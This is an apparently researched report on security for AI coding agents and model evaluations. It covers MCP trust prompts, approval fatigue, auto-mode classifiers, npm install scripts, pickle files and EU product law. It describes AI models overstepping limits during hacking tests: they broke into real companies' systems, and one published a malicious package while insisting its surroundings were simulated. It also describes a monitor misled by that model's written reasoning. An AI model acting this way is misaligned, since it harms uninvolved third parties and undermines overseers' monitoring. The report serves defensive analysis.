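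The prompts gave users different amounts of information. Gemini CLI listed the MCP servers by name, Cursor mentioned MCP in general terms, and Copilot did not mention it. Claude Code asked whether the user had created the project or trusted it. An earlier version of its prompt warned that the project could run code through MCP and let the user trust the folder with MCP switched off, an option Anthropic later removed.

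Anthropic rejected Adversa's report, arguing that a developer who accepts the prompt consents to everything in the project, including its MCP servers. Adversa agrees that the boundary lies there, but argues that Anthropic doesn't tell developers enough in the prompt about what they are accepting. Adversa has the better argument, because Anthropic had explained the risk in a sentence and offered a safer answer in the earlier prompt. A developer who opens a stranger's project to read it may well trust the folder without wanting to start its programs.

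Companies also run Claude Code on servers that automatically test proposed code changes, where nobody is present to answer a prompt. Anthropic acknowledged in *How we approach security* that Claude Code skips the trust check in non-interactive use. Adversa found that an outsider's proposed change could then start a program with access to the company's credentials.

Trust in a folder can also last longer than the user expects, so that, as with Plugin4Shell, approval of one version can end up covering code the user has never seen. The security company Mindgard reported this to OpenAI and Google, among others. According to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, OpenAI closed the report as informational and Google closed it as intended behaviour.

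### The dispute over Claude Desktop Extensions

Claude Desktop Extensions are MCP servers that Anthropic distributes as one-click bundles through its own marketplace. A flaw that the security company LayerX found in them became public in February 2026, according to *Zero-Click RCE Vulnerability in Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes 10,000+ Users* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor.

LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* criticizes the extensions for running without a sandbox, unlike Chrome extensions. Its main finding is that when a user had several extensions, Claude could read text from a calendar through one and act on it through another that could run commands on the computer. Nothing checked whether information from the calendar should be allowed to control the more powerful extension. LayerX gave the flaw a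 severity score of 10 out of 10 and said that it affected more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions.

LayerX overstates some of this. It calls the attack "zero-click", but the user had to ask Claude to act on the calendar and must already have installed an extension that could run commands. LayerX does not say how many of the 10,000 users had such an extension. It also reports that no confirmation prompt appeared. Claude Desktop can show one before each tool call, and LayerX does not say whether the tester had approved the tools beforehand.

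Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, telling LayerX that it "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. A threat model sets out which attacks a product's maker undertakes to defend against. Similarly, Anthropic's help page *Use plugins in Claude* warns that a plugin's local MCP servers run "with the same permissions as any other program you run" and tells users to install plugins only from sources they trust. This is close to the MCP project's view that a local server can already run code because the user started it.

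Anthropic's position is reasonable for a single extension. People install a tool that runs commands because they want it to control their computer, and a sandbox as strict as Chrome's would make it useless. LayerX ignores this difference in its comparison with browser extensions.

The argument that users consented to the risk is much weaker when extensions are combined. Someone who installs a calendar connector and a tool that runs commands has agreed to each of them, but has not agreed to let anyone who can send them an invitation choose the commands. Advice to install only trusted software doesn't help, because the instructions come from whoever sent the invitation.

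LayerX argued that data should not pass from a calendar to a command tool without the user's informed consent at least once. It did not demand that Anthropic sandbox every extension. Both companies rely on consent, but Anthropic looks for it when the user installs an extension, while LayerX wants it when data moves between extensions. LayerX's proposal fits the risk better, though it would add prompts. LayerX's advice to avoid all MCP connectors on important systems goes further than its evidence supports, since a user with only a calendar connector would not be exposed to this attack.

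Cowork is Anthropic's product for delegating office work to an agent. When a session runs on the user's computer, Anthropic says the code runs in an isolated virtual machine. But the warning about plugins' local servers applies in Cowork too, and an organisation's limits on network access do not cover MCP connections. Enterprise administrators can disable local servers entirely, which protects their staff but removes the PDF reader along with the dangerous tools.

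### How often users catch a dangerous command

The case for relying on consent depends on whether people read the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure had risen to 97% by August. A high acceptance rate is weak evidence by itself that users aren't reading the prompts, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would accept them too.

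Anthropic therefore ran an experiment, which it described in the August article. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

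Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which decides whether to allow an action without asking the user. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. These figures imply that neither the testers nor the classifier stopped 110 of the dangerous commands, about one in ten.

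Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to requests because they have accepted so many similar ones. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

The study probably exaggerates how careless developers are with their own work. The testers used an environment built for the study, so a bad command could not destroy anything they cared about. Anthropic also makes the product that the results favour, and it chose what counted as clearly dangerous. But even if developers caught three times as many clearly dangerous commands in their own projects, they would still miss more than half.

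Many users have set their agents to prompt them less often. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow certain commands automatically. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python or JavaScript program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. These users may have judged the risk acceptable, but some were probably just tired of approving prompts.

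A sandbox can reduce prompts without asking users to accept more risk, because the agent needs no approval for commands that stay inside the limits. In *Beyond permission prompts*, Anthropic gave this as a reason for adding a sandbox to Claude Code. Sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal testing, according to a summary on learn-anthropic.pages.dev. At that rate, a developer who would have seen 50 prompts would see eight. The experiment suggests that people pay more attention eight prompts into a session than 50 prompts in, though Anthropic has not reported testing whether users with a sandbox catch more of the dangerous commands.

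### Letting a classifier decide

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans have started in auto mode by default, while the sandbox remains off. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on these plans. Cursor similarly stopped offering new users its "Ask Every Time" mode in May, although they can get the same behaviour by leaving their list of permitted actions empty. Copilot users can choose Autopilot, in which agents approve their own actions (GitHub, 2026).

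Anthropic's data from real use also favours the classifier, but less clearly than the experiment does. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have worked on different tasks. The comparison also excludes unflagged sessions, and a model graded the harm.

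In another test, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. The classifier contributed little to this result, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without additional safeguards. Codex's automatic reviewer had a larger effect on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer on. The attacks were new to every model tested, but Trajectory had developed them against an older Claude model.

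The classifier's mistakes are the best argument for keeping the user involved. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of Claude going beyond its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change may or may not want it to overwrite the project's history. That depends on what the user meant, which no scanner can determine from the command.

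People also seem to take questions about their intentions more seriously. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, compared with 3% of permission prompts. The comparison is imperfect because a user may reject a plan for being clumsy rather than dangerous, but it suggests that consent works better when the host asks about something the user understands. The law firm's employee can say whether an agent should delete duplicate contracts, but probably can't tell from a line of code whether it will delete the right ones.

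Neither company presents its classifier as a complete defence. Cursor's *Agent Security* calls the modes "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". It also says that each MCP call needs the user's approval unless they have allowed the tool in advance, whereas in Auto-review a classifier makes that decision. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. Users therefore remain responsible for the most serious decisions, although auto mode will give them less practice at making such decisions.

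A classifier, like an approval prompt, reviews only the agent's calls, so it can't stop a local PDF-reading server from copying the user's tax records on its own. The host would have to confine the server's process to prevent that, and none of the four agents does so by default.

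## Security tests in which AI models reached real companies' systems

A coding agent's sandbox mainly protects the person who runs the agent, while a sandbox used to test a model's hacking ability protects everyone else. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during tests in environments run by the security company Irregular. The models should have had no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July and a fourth in September, and has published the most detailed account of how the isolation failed.

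### Who was meant to isolate the test

AI companies run these tests before release to learn how much a model could help an attacker. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to find a piece of secret information, the flag, on another machine in a simulated network. Testers switch off the usual filters against hacking, which would otherwise stop the model from attempting the task.

Irregular built the environments in all four of Anthropic's cases. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic explains that it told Claude in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access. No prompt listed which systems were in scope or limited where Claude could search. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the instructions in one scenario did give the internal addresses where the model should find its target.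 But giving those addresses did not forbid the model to look elsewhere, and in two of the cases Claude began searching the internet after it failed to reach the simulated target.

Anthropic blames the open connection on both a "misconfiguration" and a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". A misconfiguration means that somebody intended to close the connection but set it up wrongly, while a misunderstanding suggests that the two companies had different ideas about whether it would be closed. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for evaluations that typically had internet access. If so, Anthropic's prompts may have described a closed network that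 nobody had agreed to provide.

The prompt said the test was isolated and the testers assumed it was, but nothing in the network enforced this. The MCP project and its registry had declined certain duties in writing, so a careful reader could find the gap, but nobody had publicly refused to isolate the test. The user of the PDF reader had approved an installation, while the people harmed by the test had installed nothing, accepted no terms and did not know it was taking place.

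### Who noticed

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a different test through a previously unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the day the review began and found three incidents among 141,006 test runs the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and contacted the affected organisations. The two it could reach had not detected the intrusions.

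The fourth incident happened in January but went unnoticed until August because Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found it while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity.

Irregular says the incidents were hard to detect because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and because the logs of a hacking test are normally full of suspicious activity. Finding them by reading transcripts would indeed have been difficult, since a reviewer who picked 1,000 of those simulations at random would have had less than a 10% chance of seeing an incident. But a tester could have checked for an open connection before the first run, which is one of the precautions Anthropic says could have prevented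 the incidents.

In the case Anthropic later assessed as the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. An outside safeguard, the registry's automatic security systems, removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it.

### Anthropic's change of mind about the models

The table summarises the four incidents from Anthropic's reports.

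| Model | Whom it affected | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Third parties | Broke in after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real and continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The 15 systems that installed its package, including one at a security company whose database it then entered | Repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated and continued |
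| Internal research model | A company unrelated to the exercise | At first concluded that it had reached a replica of the internet, but later recognised its mistake and stopped |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a failure of the models to act as their developers intend). It argued that Claude had been told it was in a simulation and had, "arguably reasonably", believed it. The research model, the newest of the three then under review, had decided to stop, which Anthropic took as a reason for cautious optimism.

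In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this defence. It concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, and had acted recklessly, taking harmful actions to complete a narrow task. It also acknowledged that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

The new judgment rests partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual outputs from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5. These copies, which had not already spent hours on the task, were much more likely to recognise that the outputs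 came from a real system.

Anthropic used the same method to recheck the encouraging result from July, when the research model stopped its attack. The restarted model continued the attack in most runs, so the original decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 responded better to changes in its instructions, going ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

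### Can a model's conduct count as a safeguard?

Anthropic treats the model's conduct as one of several layers of defence and argues that Claude should behave well when other layers fail. One practical reason for this is that isolation can fail even when testers set it up properly, as the escape at OpenAI showed. Another is that some tests give the model internet access on purpose.

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran such a test in July. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute had told the models which networks they could attack and had named several systems as off limits, but had not explained how they could use the open internet. Models from OpenAI and another company still took 19 actions that the institute considered out of bounds. Its monitoring picked up unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute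 found that no harm had occurred. In a test like this, the protection of outsiders depends on how the model behaves until somebody intervenes.

But there is little evidence to support relying on that conduct alone. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built with features of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. These rates may overstate the danger, because the software running the exercise was designed to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly judged that their surroundings were simulated. Even so, a barrier that failed in a third of trials would not be considered enough to isolate a network.

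Developers test unreleased models because they don't yet know what the models can do, so relying on those models to behave well during the tests is also somewhat circular. Anthropic's own audits before release had not revealed the risk of misconduct this severe.

How a model behaves also depends on commercial choices. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was legitimately blocked. The company suspected that these exercises made the model lazier, and its employees found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic released that version, but now thinks it was a mistake to leave the exercises out. The decision weighed usability for customers against a safeguard for third parties, who had no part in making it.

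Conduct is also not fully independent of the other layers. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after a run, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed that reasoning. The classifier from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic's newer live monitors, built to detect sandbox escapes, caught the behaviour reliably.

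Ross McKerchar of the security vendor Sophos argued that OpenAI's escape was mainly a containment problem and later, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, drew the same lesson from Anthropic's July disclosure. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A closed network would have contained Claude whatever it concluded about its surroundings. A model's good conduct can reduce the damage when a barrier fails, but it is a poor reason to leave the barrier unchecked. A model also can't accept a duty, so a tester who counts on its conduct is relying on the company that trained it, and in these tests that company, Anthropic, was relying on Irregular's network.

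### The incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Google

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). A Meta spokesperson attributed the model's internet access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular", in a statement quoted in Willison's *6th August 2026* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed a similar case the day before, in which its model exploited a real website with the same name as the fictional target.

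Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May. In The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, says the model stopped each time it detected that it had accessed a real company. That is better conduct than Opus 4.7's, but Gemini had already broken in by then.

Irregular says it told all the relevant AI companies in late July. Google confirmed its incidents only on 18 September, the day The Wall Street Journal reported them. Google had decided that the incidents did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). That timing is hard to reconcile with Irregular's August report, which Irregular said it had timed to follow public comments from "all relevant customers".

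Irregular also traced the problem to "a single evaluation scenario" and argued that the disclosures did not describe materially separate incidents. But Anthropic reported that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that several incidents with the same cause are still several incidents. Irregular gave no total, so outsiders cannot tell how many organisations its tests affected.

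### What the companies changed, and who accepted liability

The companies' public statements differ in what they promise to change and whom they hold responsible.

| Company | Changes or next steps | Position on responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Live monitors that stop a run, stronger sandboxes and new rules for outside testers | Is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone" |
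| Irregular | More manual review, repeated checks of fictional names and clearer agreement with customers on each test's set-up | Attributed the name clash to "human oversight" |
| OpenAI | A review of how it agrees scope, isolation and monitoring with outside testers | Attributed the access to a misconfigured test environment |
| Meta | An investigation and a full retrospective | Attributed the access to Irregular |
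| Google | Worked with Irregular on changes to Irregular's testing | Stressed the importance of training models to act responsibly |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the most specific rules. Organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now keep the internet closed by default, verify this before every evaluation and confirm that the exercise can be solved. A monitor must be able to end a run that goes out of scope. Prompts must state what is in scope and phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than make claims about the environment that may be false. These rules come close to an execution contract and give the tester a duty that neither company had clearly held before. Anthropic has also promised to check its vendors more rigorously, but has not said whether it will test the network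 connection itself.

METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and transcripts. In an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable" and asked for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure.

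None of the five companies accepted legal liability in these statements. With its "as if" wording, Anthropic commits to making repairs, and it links this to a "blameless postmortem culture", in which engineers look for causes without assigning fault. In August, The Record reported that neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether they had notified regulators or whether any victim was considering legal action. Irregular and its customers can divide the costs between themselves by contract, but the organisations their models broke into are not party to any such contract.

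## Install scripts and model files: two older gaps that software makers narrowed

After its models broke into real systems, Anthropic told outside testers to keep internet access off by default. Makers of older software have also used defaults to reduce two similar risks. For years, installing a JavaScript package or loading an AI model from a file could run a stranger's code, and users had to decide whom to trust. The software now blocks much of that code unless the user allows it.

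### How installing a package ran its code

npm is both the package registry and the program that downloads packages from it, and GitHub owns both. Most packages need other packages, called dependencies, which often have dependencies of their own. A developer who asks for one package may therefore receive hundreds. Any of them could include an install script, a command that npm ran automatically during installation. Authors used these scripts to compile code for the user's computer or to set up a configuration.

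In 2016, npm's operators learned that a malicious install script could spread as a worm, by copying itself into the victim's own packages and publishing them. npm's *Package install scripts vulnerability* acknowledged the danger but concluded that the scripts' usefulness outweighed it. The operators said they could not guarantee that packages were safe, and that inspecting each one by hand would cost too much. They expected a worm to publish often enough to set off alarms, and they could halt all publishing if one spread.

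Developers could protect themselves by turning install scripts off. But npm's May 2026 proposal, *Make install scripts opt-in*, points out that this setting also disabled the scripts of their own projects. A developer who needed one package to compile itself had no simple way to allow only that package's script.

### The worms of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Shai-Hulud, a worm of the kind npm had described, spread through more than 500 packages. It stole the tokens that package maintainers use to publish, then released infected versions of their other packages. Another wave followed in November. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in May 2026 one compromised account published 639 malicious versions of @antv packages within an hour.

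A variant called ChainDrop began to spread on 4 August. Muncaster (2026) reported in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* that the worm had compromised more than 430 packages. The two billion installs in the title measure the packages' usual popularity, not the number of computers infected.

The attackers started with the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a data storage library. They released the infected versions through the project's usual automated process, so the packages had valid provenance, a signed record of where a package was built. The record was accurate, but provenance does not show that code is safe. Microsoft found that ChainDrop could also add files to the Claude and Visual Studio Code settings in a victim's repositories, so later use of those tools could restart the malware without another npm installation.

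The hijacking of Axios, a package with more than 100 million weekly downloads, shows why install scripts deserve separate treatment. In March 2026, attackers added a dependency that Axios's own code never used, only so that npm would run the dependency's install script.

Other attacks don't need install scripts. npm's proposal lists the September 2025 compromise of chalk, debug and 17 other packages as an install-script attack, apparently by mistake. The malicious code was in the packages' ordinary files and ran in the browsers of people who visited affected websites, so blocking install scripts would not have stopped it.

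### From pnpm 10 to npm 12

npm was the last major JavaScript package manager to block dependencies' install scripts by default. The table combines the history in npm's proposal with GitHub's release announcement.

| Package manager | When it began blocking scripts by default | How exceptions work |
|---|---|---|
| Yarn | Version 2, in 2020 | The developer allows individual packages |
| Bun | When it first supported installing packages | About 400 packages are trusted in advance, and the developer can add others |
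| Deno | When it first supported npm packages | The developer allows individual packages |
| pnpm | Version 10, in January 2025 | The developer allows individual packages |
| npm | Version 12, in July 2026 | The developer allows individual packages |

pnpm made the change eight months before Shai-Hulud. Until then, as pnpm (2025) explains, installing anything meant trusting every dependency to run arbitrary code. The new default caused a dispute over compatibility and changes to developers' routines, according to Gooding (2025), in *pnpm 10.0.0 Blocks Lifecycle Scripts by Default*. It also left a gap, because packages fetched directly from a Git repository could still run a preparation script. Kochan, in *pnpm 10.26*, announced that pnpm had closed it.

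A common objection to an earlier version of npm's proposal, from 2021, was that too many packages depended on install scripts, especially packages that compile code for a particular computer. Many popular packages now supply ready-compiled files for each operating system instead. By June 2026, GitHub was calling install scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", as quoted in The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026).

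npm v12 skips a dependency's install scripts unless the project's settings allow them, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). It also refuses dependencies from Git repositories and web addresses unless the developer permits them. Previously, a package from Git could run code even if the developer had turned scripts off.

Under the proposal, an approval covers only the installed version by default, so a later version needs a new one. npm checks the approval against the identity it recorded when it resolved the package, not the name the package gives itself, so a malicious package can't pass by using an approved package's name. The coding agents affected by Plugin4Shell had no similar check that the plugin version they received was the one they had requested.

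### What the new default cost, and whether it helped

Relatively few packages needed to change. Semgrep's *RIP post/preinstall scripts* (2026) cites 2022 research that found install scripts in about 2.2% of npm packages. But thousands of projects can depend on one popular package, and some packages do not work properly unless their scripts run. On the forum of Node-RED, a tool for connecting devices and online services, *A reminder about the turning off of npm install scripts* advised add-on developers to look for alternatives.

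Other developers have to review the scripts their projects use and record which ones to allow. npm's proposal includes a command that approves everything still waiting for review. The command makes the change easier to adopt, but a developer in a hurry can bring back most of the old risk by running it.

Many developers did not get the new default straight away. npm usually comes with Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. In August 2026, the long-term support release of Node.js 24 still included npm 11, which warns about unreviewed scripts but runs them. The npm team had asked for Node.js 24 and 26 to get the stricter defaults as well.

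It is too early to tell whether npm 12 has reduced harm overall. ChainDrop spread less than a month after the release and still relied mainly on an install script. Microsoft advised organisations to move to npm 12, which would block that script unless someone had approved it, but its analysis does not compare infections under the old and new versions. Woollacott mentions a 111-day gap between the May outbreak and the same malware's return in September. That gap is poor evidence of improvement because ChainDrop spread during it.

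The September case also exposed a weakness in npm's scanning, on which the MCP Registry relies. npm had begun holding each new package for five to fifteen minutes while an automated system checked it. Four packages got through with exactly the same malicious file as in May, although security companies had published its hash months earlier. Blocking unapproved scripts, by contrast, does not depend on recognising the malware.

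OpenSourceMalware welcomed npm's new defaults but called them "in part, theatre". The criticism is fair if developers think the defaults protect them against malicious packages in general. Code that cannot run during installation can still run when a developer uses the package, as npm's operators warned in 2016.

GitHub is also trying to make it harder for a worm to spread after it has run. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), tokens that skip two-factor authentication will lose the ability to publish directly around January 2027, and a person will have to approve each release made with one. This should limit what a thief can do with a stolen token, but ChainDrop could also publish through projects' automated release systems, which GitHub recommends as a replacement for these tokens.

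### Model files

AI developers had a similar problem with pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects to a file. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these can include function calls, so loading the file can run code. Python's documentation warns users to load only pickles they trust. PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, nevertheless adopted pickle for its model files. Those files are mostly weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a program can read without running any code from the file.

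Many people download models from the Hugging Face Hub, a public site for sharing them. The Hub scanned pickle files for malware and listed the functions they referred to, but users could still download a file that carried a warning. PyTorch then loaded the file on the user's computer and carried out its instructions. The Hub's operator could inspect the file but could not control how users loaded it, while PyTorch's developers controlled the loading but left users to judge the source. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that the Hub's scanner had not flagged.

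Hugging Face introduced a different format, safetensors, in 2022. A safetensors file contains a header, which lists the name, shape, number type and position of each block of weights, and then the weights themselves. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so a program loading the file only has to read data. An outside security audit in 2023 found no flaw that would let a file run code, and later that year Hugging Face's Transformers library began saving models as safetensors by default.

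The format cannot store arbitrary Python objects, so developers who had saved more than weights had to keep the rest elsewhere. It also covers only the weights file, and some models come with their own Python code, which Transformers runs only if the user explicitly agrees to trust it.

To deal with existing pickle files, PyTorch's developers added an optional restricted loader in October 2022. It accepts only weights, simple data and any other types the user has approved. They made it the default in PyTorch 2.6, in January 2025. Programs that loaded complete Python objects then stopped working until their developers approved the necessary types or switched the restriction off.

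*PickleBall*, a 2025 paper by Kellas and colleagues, found that 44.9% of popular models on the Hub still used pickle, and that restricted loaders could not open 15% of those. Developers who need one of the models that won't load have a reason to turn the protection off.

The restricted loader has also had flaws. One let a malicious file run code until PyTorch 2.6 fixed it, and another could corrupt the computer's memory until version 2.10 fixed it in early 2026. Safetensors offers stronger protection because its loader doesn't have to separate safe instructions from dangerous ones. Neither the spread of safetensors nor PyTorch's new default shows how many attacks they prevented, so the argument for both, as for npm 12, is based on how they work.

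### Why agents' tools are harder to restrict

Blocking install scripts does little to contain a malicious PDF reader distributed as an MCP server. npm 12 could stop the package from running a script during installation, but the host would then start the server with the user's permissions. The package's author would only have to move the malicious code from the install script into the server.

npm's proposal addresses the objection that developers will run a package's code anyway. It points out that many computers install packages they never run, such as machines that only assemble a website. Install scripts can also run with higher privileges than the finished program, or start after a typing mistake before the developer notices. These are good reasons to block the scripts, but they matter less when a user installs a tool for an agent to run at once.

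A skill that contains only written instructions is closer to a safetensors file, because a host can load it without running any code from the folder. But if the agent has other tools, the model may follow the instructions and write a harmful command itself.

A host's maker could still apply the same approach to what a tool can access instead of whether it runs. The PDF reader could start with minimal access, and the user could approve more for that exact version. The npm proposal considered sandboxing install scripts but left that for separate work, because a sandbox would be harder to build than a list of exceptions and more likely to break existing packages. A list of allowed programs would not be enough for agents' tools, because it would include every tool the user wanted.

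Restricting access would probably also disrupt more software than npm 12 did, because only a small share of packages had install scripts, while many agent tools exist to open files, contact services or use the user's accounts. To prepare developers, npm warned about unreviewed scripts in version 11 before blocking them in version 12. A host could similarly record which files and addresses each server uses before enforcing limits, although a malicious server might do nothing harmful during that period.

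## European product law and official guidance

npm and PyTorch's developers tightened their defaults voluntarily, and an agent's maker is free not to follow them. Product law can remove that freedom by giving one party a duty that its own documentation assigns to somebody else. The European Union has two laws that may do this. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and hardware on the EU market, and the new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products. Neither law mentions MCP servers or skills, so applying them to agents takes some interpretation. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) has published advice on MCP, which creates no such duties.

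### What manufacturers must do

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, places most of its duties on manufacturers. A manufacturer is a person or company that develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name. The product can be free if the manufacturer supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, which can include offering a free program as a platform for selling other services. Supplying a free coding agent that earns money through paid access to its maker's models is therefore probably a commercial activity.

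Under Article 13, manufacturers must assess a product's security risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable use, and act on the results from design through maintenance. The security requirements in Annex I include a secure default configuration and limits on the ways an attacker can reach the product. Manufacturers must deal with vulnerabilities for as long as people are likely to use the product, normally at least five years.

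Article 13(5) also requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they integrate third-party components, so that the components don't compromise the product. This includes open-source components whose authors have no duties under the Act. Depending on the risk, a manufacturer might check a component's update history, search vulnerability databases or run its own security tests. Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell the maintainer, deal with the problem and share any fix it has written.

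A company that sells an application built on MCP's SDK must therefore secure the application, regardless of what the SDK's maintainers have declined to do. However, Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of official guidance, explains that manufacturers do not become responsible for an open-source component's own compliance. LangChain told OX Security that the application's author must validate untrusted input, which is close to the Act's approach when that author is a commercial manufacturer.

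The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report incidents and exploited vulnerabilities began on 11 September 2026, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* restated both dates in July. The guidance it announced is not binding. In October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that national governments had agreed a position on simplifying cyber reporting rules. The European Parliament must also agree before the law can change.

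Manufacturers have also lacked detailed technical standards to follow. A product that meets a standard recognised by the EU is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. But the EU had recognised none for the Act by late July 2026, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. An agent's maker therefore had no recognised standard to check on whether local MCP servers could be left outside a sandbox.

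Agents change often, but an update counts as a new product only if it is a substantial modification. A new function counts as one if it raises the security risk in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen. Giving a chat application the ability to start local programs would probably qualify, while a routine security fix normally would not.

### Reporting since September 2026

Under Article 14, manufacturers must report two kinds of event to a designated national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) summarises the deadlines.

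| Event | Early warning | Fuller notification | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actively exploited vulnerability | Within 24 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available |
| Severe security incident | Within 24 hours | Within 72 hours | Within one month of the fuller notification |

The first two deadlines run from the moment the manufacturer becomes aware of the event. It must also inform the affected users.

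A vulnerability is "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A flaw that only security researchers have demonstrated does not qualify. AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell six days after the reporting duty began, but its demonstration alone would not have obliged the four vendors to notify anyone. From December 2027, manufacturers must also publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed, which will make it harder to fix flaws quietly, as Anthropic did.

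The test for a severe incident is broader and includes an event that has led, or could lead, to malicious code running in the product or on a user's systems. Suppose the PDF reader begins copying tax records from every computer where a particular desktop assistant has started it. The assistant's maker might have to report this as an incident affecting its own product. But the maker could argue that the assistant worked as designed and the fault was only in the PDF reader, and the definition doesn't clearly settle the question.

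Article 14 concerns products on the market, so it would not cover an unreleased model that breaks into a stranger's systems during a test, even though the harm may be greater.

### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

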